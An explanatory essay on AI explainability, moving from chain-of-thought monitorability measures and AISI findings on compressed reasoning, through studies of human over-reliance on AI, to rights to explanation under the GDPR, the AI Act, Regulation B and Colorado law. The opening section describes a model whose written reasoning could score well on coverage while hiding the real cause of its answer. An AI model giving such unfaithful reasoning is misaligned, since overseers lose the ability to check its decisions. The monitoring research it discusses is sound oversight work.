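A model's written reasoning is useful only if someone can understand it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose two measures. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. The researchers have a language model rate both, and they checked that its ratings made sense by giving it reasoning they had deliberately degraded. Several frontier models scored highly on both measures when tested on difficult benchmarks.

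High coverage does not guarantee that the text gives the real reason for an answer. In the example with the professor's note, a complete page of correct algebra would get the highest coverage score even if the model had chosen B because of the note. Astra's justifications in the health test, which looked independent, could also score well. The measure is better for detecting reasoning that has become too short or garbled to follow, and developers could use it to check how a change in training affects the text.

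There are early signs of such a change. According to the Astra card, AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Its reasoning is generally understandable but contains more unclear phrases. AISI expects that some of these, such as the names of OpenAI's internal categories for cyber requests, would make sense to a reader who knew the context.

AISI based this assessment on single exchanges. It has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible late in longer tasks, where a person reconstructing an incident would have the most text to read. Outsiders usually have to rely on summaries because companies hide the raw reasoning, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing in AISI's long simulated cyber tasks.

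An automated rater may also be a poor substitute for a human reader. A language model could understand another model's shorthand better than a judge or an accident investigator could, especially if the two models had similar training. Researchers could test this by giving people the same compressed passages and asking them what the model did.

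## If a system is accurate, does it also need to be explained?

An accurate system does not always need an explanation. If people have tested it on the kinds of cases it will be used for, knowing how it works may add little. Explanations matter more when the tests could have missed something, or when someone has to question a particular decision. But in the best-known experiments, showing explanations to decision-makers did not make their decisions more accurate, and sometimes made the system's mistakes harder to notice.

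### The case for accuracy alone

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors used these drugs because experience and trials showed that they helped. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should judge opaque AI in the same way. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out this reasoning before disputing it. The argument is that doctors have a duty to prevent harm, and a less accurate system harms patients by missing illnesses or causing unnecessary tests. Hospitals should therefore not give up accuracy to get an explanation where medicine does not understand the underlying causes well.

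Suppose 1,000 of the people who attend a screening programme have cancer. If a black-box model finds 90% of them and a readable model finds 87%, the readable model misses 30 more people. Anyone who prefers the readable model has to explain what benefit to patients makes up for those missed cancers.

A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

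The comparison with drugs sets a higher standard than it seems to, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients, while an accuracy test usually measures whether a model's outputs match the known answers for old cases. London accepts this, and wants hospitals to test AI in trials that measure patients' outcomes and to use it only for the tasks it was tested on.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma also defend opaque medical AI, but they too require more than a good test score. Buijsman explains that their view would rule out a system that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces, however well it did on a technical test, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality.

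Relying on accuracy alone means assuming that future cases will resemble the test cases and that accurate outputs will lead to accurate decisions. A test score cannot confirm either assumption.

### Interpretability as a means to something else

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. She thinks they should look for the best way to achieve that aim, which may not involve interpreting the model. Her clearest example is discrimination, which auditors can look for without knowing how a system works, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

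Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of an output from its justification. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021), a summary of her paper, quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. A complete trace of a neural network could likewise be accurate but useless as a justification. But Krishnan says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the idea of interpretability.

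Krishnan's argument is weakest where a person has to combine their own judgement with a system's output. She suggests that knowing which facts the system considered is enough. Buijsman replies that in several experiments, showing people how much each fact had mattered to a prediction improved their decisions little or not at all. But those experiments tested something slightly different from what Krishnan suggests. A full list of the facts behind a COMPAS score would show a judge that the seriousness of the current charge is missing, while a ranking of the most important facts might not.

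### Whether machines face a double standard

Another defence of opaque AI is that people are opaque too. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, attributes the following argument to John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) in order to reject it:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as the people who make decisions.
2. If that is true, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
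3. The worry is therefore a mistake.

There is good evidence that people often do not know what influenced them and make up reasons afterwards. A judge can say which factors mattered most in a sentencing decision, but not how her brain weighted them. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of AI decisions, but think the explanation should resemble the reasons people give one another, such as which factors counted most. They object to regulators demanding to see a system's inner workings, which nobody demands of a judge.

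The comparison with people leaves out that others can challenge a stated reason. Even if a judge's reasons are not what really moved her, a lawyer can argue that they don't fit the evidence, and an appeal court may overturn the ruling if they don't support it. A risk score of 7 out of 10 gives the lawyer no reasoning to challenge. Buijsman points out that someone who accepts every fact behind a decision may still dispute the reasoning, but only if they know what it was. Zerilli and colleagues answer that appeals are limited and that courts rarely review some parts of a judge's discretion.

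That answer supports the first premise but not the second. If human decisions are too opaque, then equally opaque AI decisions are too.

Zerilli and colleagues also reject the argument that AI needs a higher standard because one model can decide millions of cases. They reply that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, so the standard should depend on what is at stake, regardless of who or what decides. This principle is reasonable, but it would still require a lot of transparency from a widely used model. Günther and Kasirzadeh go further in *Algorithmic and human decision making* and defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

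The comparison with people is closer than it was in 2019, because language models can now give reasons and answer questions about them as fluently as a person, and their reasons can be unfaithful in much the same way. But an investigator can run a model again with one fact changed and see whether its answer changes, which is impossible with a judge. A model's stated reasons are therefore easier to check than a person's, provided that someone outside the company can run the test.

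### Mistakes that a test can miss

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as lower risk than those without it. The records supported this because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which improved their chances of survival. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care would have put these patients in danger.

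An ordinary accuracy test could not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. Caruana and colleagues preferred a more readable model, in which they could change the weight given to asthma. London objects that the original model correctly predicted the risk under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different question. London is right, but somebody first has to notice that the question is different. A trial of the model in actual use might have shown the danger, but only after doctors had begun to act on the scores.

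*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) draws on more than a hundred projects with governments and charities. One example is a model that predicts which police officers are most likely to be involved in misconduct or unjustified force over the next year. A department may take a long time to rule on whether an incident was justified. If developers train the model on completed records, it can learn from a field that reflects the ruling, which nobody would know when making a real prediction.

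This is called data leakage. The model will look very accurate if the test records contain the same field, but it will do much worse in use. A list of the inputs that most affect the model's predictions would show the field near the top, and a developer who saw it there would know something was wrong. Testing the model on real predictions would expose the same error, but the department would have to wait a year for the results.

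Conditions also change after a test. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model will work beyond the data it was built on. An explanation can show what the model depends on, so that people know which changes to watch for, but it cannot guarantee that the model will work on new data.

Sometimes people can work out the cause of a mistake without looking inside the system. Buijsman's example is Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. The moon's shape and colour are enough to explain the error. He expects explanations to help more with subtler mistakes, but concedes that hoping to use them for precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking.

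### How an accurate system can lead to worse decisions

Buijsman accepts that outcomes are what matter. His main reply to London is that a person usually makes the final decision in high-stakes work, so the system's accuracy is only one influence on the accuracy of the result.

In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked on fewer things, apparently because they expected the better system to do the work. In another study, consultants who used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, gave answers to a business problem that were 23% worse than those of consultants who worked without it. The drop was larger among those who had been briefly trained to use the model. Newer models would probably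 do better on that problem, but people can still rely on them too much in areas where the models are weak.

Telling people how accurate a system is does not solve this. In an experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues, participants who believed a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those who believed it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time.

These results show that accurate outputs are not enough, but they do not show that explanations would help. That depends on how people respond to them.

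### What explanations change

Researchers have measured at least three effects of explanations, which are easy to confuse:

- trust, meaning how much confidence people have in a system or how often they follow it
- decision accuracy, meaning how often the person's final answer is right
- error detection, meaning how well people notice and correct the system's mistakes.

Trusting an AI more can improve people's decisions even if they get worse at detecting its errors. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a person working alone is right in 70. Someone who follows the AI every time will get 90 right but detect none of its 10 errors. This may be acceptable for sorting post, but it defeats the purpose of having a person check the system.

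In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues measured all three in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people saw the weights, and others saw only the prediction. On the apartments used to compare the groups, everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

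People who saw the weights of the two-fact model understood it best, as measured by how well they guessed its predictions. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model's predictions than people who had the eight-fact black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale (0.23 standard deviations). When the researchers repeated the experiment with lower apartment prices, this difference shrank to 0.07 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. People who saw the two-fact model's weights did not follow its predictions more closely in either experiment. They would have been more accurate if they had, because the model alone did better on typical apartments than people who adjusted its estimates.

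To test whether people would catch the model's errors, the researchers used apartments that it would badly overprice. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms got an extra $700,000 for two bathrooms that few buyers would want. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who could not. This effect appeared in three of the four experiments, and the published test statistics imply that it was small to moderate, roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

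The other experiment suggests why. Participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the weights then made no difference to how well they detected errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the final experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved people's estimates, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

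The participants were members of the public, and estate agents might have noticed the extra bathrooms at once. All the experiments also used one kind of model for one task. But the results count against Buijsman's view that explanations failed in similar experiments because they did not make people understand the system. Here people did understand the simple model better, and it did not help them correct its mistakes.

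### Whether explanations make a team more accurate than the AI

Many earlier studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained itself. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would have raised their scores. The table compares three of those studies with the beer-review task from the 2020 experiment.

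| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Judging beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 82% | 84% | 88% |

In the first three tasks, the AI alone would have been more accurate than the AI and a person together. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge beer or book reviews, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Participants received the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also received an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer.

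People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, and the other two tasks gave the same overall result.

That small change is the net result of two larger ones. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so participants may have learned to distrust the AI after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

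One of the researchers, not the AI, wrote the explanations for the law questions. The researcher wrote a short argument for each possible answer, including the wrong ones, in the same tone, so people who saw a wrong answer also saw a competent defence of it. This resembles what a language model can produce today and suggests that better-written explanations could make over-reliance worse.

### Explanations from language models

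*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reviews earlier evidence that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without checking their facts or logic. It proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compares predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by explanations from a language model. People relied on the AI more when they had explanations, but much of the increase came from cases in which its prediction was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. The split between right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but it agrees with what Bansal and colleagues found. The most persuasive explanations also made people slower, although the type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation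 in response times.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions correctly 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages even though the explanation did not improve accuracy. Kendall's W, an effect size from 0 to 1 that measures how consistently participants' results followed the same order, was 0.70 for accuracy and 0.13 for confidence. Both figures cover all three stages, so the accuracy figure mainly reflects the benefit of seeing the AI's answer. The statistics imply a sample of only about 27, too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations.

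Some studies have had better results. Buijsman cites a 2024 experiment by Nicolas Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who received only answers relied on the chatbot more than those who also received explanations, even after it became less accurate. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, and Sander de Jong and colleagues, reduced over-reliance with explanations designed to make the AI's answers easier to check.

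Much of the disagreement between studies may come from how easy the AI's explanations were to check. If an AI tells a lawyer that a contract allows early termination and points to clause 14, she can read the clause to check. If it instead gives her a fluent paragraph about contract law, she has a reason to agree but may have to redo most of the research to find a mistake.

### When an explanation adds something to testing

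The best evidence for explanations concerns people who look for faults before a system goes into use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartments on which participants missed its mistakes. Seeing the weights helped the researchers predict the model's mistakes but made it harder for participants to notice one in front of them. A developer or auditor has time to ask which inputs would produce a bad result, and can then test those inputs.

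During use, an explanation is most likely to help if a person can check it faster than they could redo the task. Organisations should test this by counting how many of the system's mistakes are caught by the people who will do the work. Asking those people whether they like the explanations or feel more confident is a poor substitute. Warning them that a case is unusual, or asking for their own judgement first, may help more than showing how the model works.

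An accurate prediction can also leave people without enough information to act. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a model that identifies students who may not finish high school on time. One student may be struggling with a course, another may be bullied, and a third may have no reliable way to get to school. Testing can show that the model finds the right students, but not what help each of them needs. An explanation can point to a possible cause, but someone who knows the student has to confirm it, because a fact that predicts a problem may not have caused it.

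People affected by a decision may need to know the reasons for it before they can contest it, even if the system is right more often than any human. They can't tell from a low error rate whether their own case is one of the errors.

Explaining an AI system matters less when people can justify the final decision without it. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee decides the rest without AI, so anyone whose claim is rejected can get reasons from a person. Another system suggests tests that would reduce a doctor's uncertainty about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the doctor makes the diagnosis.

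A Swedish study of breast cancer screening replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI system. The radiologist and the AI examined each scan independently, and either could send a patient for further tests. This saved work and improved cancer detection. If only the AI flagged a patient, she might not learn why, but the further tests would give her doctors evidence of their own.

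## What does a person affected by a decision need to be told?

Suppose a lender gives each applicant 2 points for every €10,000 of income, takes away 3 points for every missed payment, and approves anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant with an income of €40,000 and two missed payments gets 8 − 6 = 2 points, so the lender refuses her. The lender could then disclose at least four things.

| Disclosure | What the lender would say | Correct a fact | Change conduct | Challenge the rule |
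|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | "2 points per €10,000 of income, minus 3 per missed payment. You needed 5." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main reasons | "Your missed payments and your income." | Partly | Partly | Only the choice of factors |
| Counterfactual explanation | "We would have approved you with an income of €55,000, or with one missed payment." | Yes | Yes | A little |
| Error rates | "We refuse 20% of the people who would have repaid us." | No | No | Yes |

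Suppose one of the missed payments belongs to another customer with the same name. Without it she would score 5, so she could see from either the formula or the counterfactual that correcting the record would get her the loan. If she were given only the main reasons, she would know which records to check, but not whether one correction would be enough.

If the record of a missed payment is right, she cannot undo it, although lenders often stop counting missed payments after some years. She could also try to earn €15,000 more. She would learn from the main reasons that a higher income might help, but not how much higher it would need to be.

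To challenge the rule, she has to know something about it. The formula shows that one missed payment, however small, cancels out €15,000 of income, and she might argue that this is unreasonable. She may also have grounds for a discrimination complaint if error rates show that the lender refuses 15% of the men who would have repaid and 25% of the women who would have. Those rates don't show whether the lender was wrong about her, and they are hard to measure because lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

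For this lender, the formula is the most useful of the four, since the applicant can work out the main reasons and the counterfactuals from it. That is only because it has two terms. A formula that combines the results of a thousand decision trees would tell her almost nothing. (Publishing a formula may also help people to game it, a cost that the next section considers.)

### Why people are owed an explanation

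In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations from institutions that hold power over them. She bases this right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", meaning the ability to represent one's own interests to decision-makers. People need to know the rules in advance so they can plan around them. After a decision, they need to know how the rules led to it so they can point out mistakes or unfair treatment.

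Vredenburgh thinks that people are owed a causal explanation of how the rules produced the decision and a normative explanation of why the institution has those rules. Nothing in the table provides the normative explanation. Even with the complete formula, the applicant wouldn't know why a missed payment deducts 3 points rather than 1.

Her argument also supports giving people explanations even when the decisions are accurate. A secret rule could predict defaults perfectly and still leave people unable to plan. An auditor could check the rule on everyone's behalf, but would not know that one applicant's file contains someone else's missed payment.

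In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argue that people harmed by a decision usually want someone to put it right, and that most lack the time, money and expertise to make much use of an explanation. This is a good reason not to rely on individual rights alone, but a weaker objection to short explanations that an applicant can act on in an afternoon, such as one that leads her to an error in her file.

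### The case for counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a short explanation of this kind in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and find out what to change to get a better result next time. They argued that a counterfactual explanation could do all three without anyone having to understand how the model works.

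A computer can find one by searching for an altered version of the applicant that reaches the desired score with as little change as possible. It looks for the altered record x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the score of the altered record, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d(x, x′) is the distance between her real record and the altered one. The search raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each fact by how much that fact typically varies between people, then add up the results. Without the division, a change of €15,000 would count as 15,000 times as large as one missed payment.

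The search runs the model itself, so the result is true of the model. The lender also reveals much less than it would by publishing its formula. Wachter and colleagues saw this as an advantage because companies would have less reason to object that an explanation exposed their trade secrets.

### Who chooses the counterfactual

The applicant already has two counterfactuals, and combinations of changes would give her more. Someone refused by a model with fifty inputs could have thousands. They may all be true, so the lender, or whoever wrote its software, has to choose which to report.

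The search method doesn't remove this choice. Suppose income typically varies by €10,000 and missed payments by 1. Raising her income by €15,000 is then a distance of 1.5 and removing one missed payment is a distance of 1, so the search reports the missed payment. If income typically varies by €20,000, the income distance falls to 0.75 and the search reports income instead. Neither result reflects how difficult the change would be for her.

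A lender could also use the choice of counterfactual to hide a factor in its decision. If it took 3 points from everyone in certain districts, an applicant there with €40,000 and one missed payment would score 8 − 3 − 3 = 2. The lender could truthfully tell her that an income of €55,000 would have been enough and never mention the district. Wachter and colleagues recognise that a counterfactual that leaves someone's race unchanged is no evidence that the model ignores race, although one that changes it is evidence that the model depends on race. They suggest giving people several counterfactuals, which makes it harder to hide a factor, but the lender still chooses which ones to give.

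*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), by Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan, adds that the facts a model uses often don't correspond to things people can do. The applicant might take a better-paid job, but if the model also counts time with the current employer, she would lose points for changing jobs. The lender may also have changed its model by the time she applies again. If it raised the minimum score to 6, an income of €55,000 would no longer be enough.

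The objection about choice also applies to main reasons, where a lender has more freedom because it doesn't have to say how much each reason mattered. The best answer is to limit the choice. For each fact that counted against the applicant, a regulator could require lenders to report the smallest change that would have been enough to reverse the decision. This rule would produce exactly the two counterfactuals in the table, and in the other example it would reveal the district.

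### Why source code is not the answer

Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision was fair. It isn't sufficient because code can be too complicated for even experts to predict what it will do in every case. If a model learned its rule from data, the code may contain only the training method. The person affected would also have no proof that the published code was the code used to make the decision.

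It isn't necessary because cryptography can prove some facts about a rule while the rule stays secret. The lender in the example could proceed as follows:

1. Before it takes any applications, it combines its formula with a long random number, puts both through a one-way function and publishes the result. This commits the lender to the formula without revealing it.
2. With each decision, it issues a mathematical proof that the committed formula gives this score for this applicant's data.
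3. If there is a dispute, a court can order the lender to reveal the formula and check it against the published commitment.

The applicant could then be sure that the lender had used the same rule for her as for everyone else, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. She still wouldn't know what the rule was or whether it was a good one. Such a proof therefore can't replace an explanation, but it could show that an explanation is true, which mattered in the leading European case.

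### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person express a view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

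For years, scholars disputed whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, but recitals introduce a law and are not binding by themselves. The CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), finding a "genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h). It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

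CK, as the judgment calls her, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had scored her, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that heard the dispute, the information Dun & Bradstreet sent her also showed her credit standing as very good, which contradicted the assessment the operator had acted on.

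An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should receive her data, the formula, the value the formula gave to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to list other scores it had calculated with the same rule over a year. Instead of adopting this list, the CJEU requires an intelligible account of the procedure the company actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, and a model's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

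The judges also suggested that, for profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed something very similar, though the judgment permits such counterfactual explanations without requiring them.

A single counterfactual would probably not be enough, because the judgment requires that the applicant be able to understand which of her data the lender used. If the lender in the example said only that €55,000 would have been enough, she would not learn that it had counted her missed payments. Giving her both counterfactuals would solve this.

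Austrian law generally denied people access to information about how a company had used their data if disclosure would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that this general exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A judge might therefore read the whole formula and let CK see only a summary.

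Much still depends on what counts as a solely automated decision. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet calculated the score, but the phone operator refused the contract. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the CJEU had addressed this in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, under which the score itself counts as the decision if the lender or other business "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the scoring company could say that it decides nothing, and the lender could say that it doesn't know the formula. The ruling leaves national courts to judge how strongly a business relied on a score when an employee also looked at other evidence.

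French law gives people more detail about public decisions. Since 2016, public bodies that use an algorithm to make or support a decision about someone have had to tell that person, on request, which data the algorithm processed, where the data came from and what operations the algorithm carried out. They must also disclose the parameters and, where appropriate, the weights as applied to that person's case. A French public lender might have to tell the applicant that she gained 8 points for income and lost 6 for missed payments.

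### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many decisions that people make with the help of AI, which the GDPR right may not cover. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including ones that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. In those cases, the organisation must give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

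Article 86 has formally applied since the AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left that date unchanged but postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, on which Article 86 depends. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the requirements on credit scoring and similar uses. In practice, people will probably not be able to rely on Article 86 until then, although a court could read the provisions differently.

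Under the European Union's amended text, the AI Act applies to high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A bank that introduces a scoring system in 2027 and doesn't change its design might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR could still require one.

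Article 86 might not apply to the lender in the example. The AI Act's definition of an AI system is not meant to cover rules written entirely by people, so a points formula written by an employee would fall outside it. If a computer had learned the same formula from past loans, Article 86 could apply. The applicant needs the same information in both cases, and the GDPR does not distinguish between them.

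### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, US lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give applicants the specific principal reasons or tell them they can ask for those reasons. Saying that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards is not enough. The official commentary suggests more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also says the reasons must be factors the lender scored, but the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

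The commentary allows more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with people who only just qualified, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which she scored furthest below that group's average. Suppose she gained 8 points for income and lost 6 for missed payments. If those who only just qualified gained an average of 7 points for income and lost 1.5 for missed payments, she is 1 point above them on income and 4.5 below on missed payments, so the main reason is her missed payments. If all applicants gained an average of 12 points for income and lost 3 for missed payments, she is 4 points below them on income and 3 below on missed payments, so the main reason is her income. Two lenders using the same formula could therefore lawfully give her different main reasons.

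The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, said in a 2022 circular that the duty to give reasons applies however complex a lender's algorithm is. A lender may not use a model for credit decisions if the model is too opaque for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form. If a model rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

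The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether either circular is still in effect before relying on it. The duty itself comes from the Act and Regulation B, which make no exception for algorithms. Without the circulars, a lender could more easily argue in court that a vague reason was specific enough, but it could not argue that its model was too complicated to explain.

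### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The old law would have required companies to give people the reasons for an adverse decision. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires less. It covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in areas such as lending, jobs, housing and education, if an automated system "materially influenced" them. When the governor signed it in May, a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could have delayed its start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

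Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the company must give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also tell them how to find out more about the system and the types, categories and sources of personal data used, how to correct wrong data, and how to ask for a human review. The company has to provide that review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable".

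The statute doesn't expressly require the company to state its main reasons. The human reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output, but the person who asked for the review has no clear right to it. This matters less in lending, because Regulation B already requires lenders to give reasons. A rejected rental or job applicant may get only a general account of what the system did.

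The state attorney general must set the details by rule and published a draft in October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objects to much of it on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The draft would make companies name each source of personal data, including data brokers, and give people their final score or ranking on request. Crenshaw wants companies to have to name only categories of sources, since tracing every supplier may be impossible. But the supplier's name may be the most useful thing the lender could disclose to the applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment, because otherwise the mistake could reappear in her next application.

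The draft also presumes that a system influenced a decision if the person deciding saw its output and reached the same result. Crenshaw points out that an employee could reach that result for independent reasons, but the company can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Without the presumption, an applicant would have to prove what the employee was thinking.

Enforcement may be weak. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the US privacy group EPIC, criticises the number of exempt industries and the lack of a right for individuals to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. For the law's first fiscal year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the state's department of law $46,190, assuming the extra work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

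### What remains for courts to decide

Under these laws, a bare result is not enough. A lender can't give "your score was too low" as a reason under Regulation B, and an Austrian court found Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting insufficient. But none of the laws lists everything an applicant must receive. Courts will have to decide how many reasons or counterfactuals are enough. They will also have to decide whether a formula as simple as the lender's could be a sufficient explanation by itself, since the CJEU ruled out only complex formulas.

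Courts also have to deal with false explanations. A company breaches the GDPR if it describes a procedure other than the one it applied, but an applicant may have no way of knowing. CK could tell that something was wrong only because her good rating contradicted the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a plausible but false account of a bad rating, she would have had little reason to doubt it. A data protection authority, or in some cases a court, can demand the information needed to check, but someone first has to suspect a problem. A commitment of the kind Kroll and colleagues describe would let applicants check for themselves, but none of these laws requires one.

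These laws also don't require a lender to give applicants the justification for its rule that Vredenburgh thinks they are owed. The applicant can learn that her missed payments counted against her, but these laws give her no right to be told why the lender deducts 3 points for each one. If she thinks the rule is unfair, she will usually have to rely on discrimination law. Her best evidence would be error rates for different groups, but none of these laws gives her a clear right to see them.

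## What does revealing more cost, and can limited access reduce the cost?

Revealing more about an AI system can help applicants game it, competitors copy it and attackers misuse it. Showing the information only to auditors, regulators or courts can prevent much of the copying and misuse. It does less to prevent gaming, because the applicants who could game a rule are also the people who need to know it.

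### Gaming a published rule

People game a rule when they change the facts it measures without changing the outcome it predicts. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues model this in *Strategic Classification* (2015) as a game between a Jury, which designs a rule for sorting people, and a Contestant, who knows the rule and can alter her data. She alters it only if a better result is worth more to her than what she must give up to make the change. The Jury wants to sort people by their original data.

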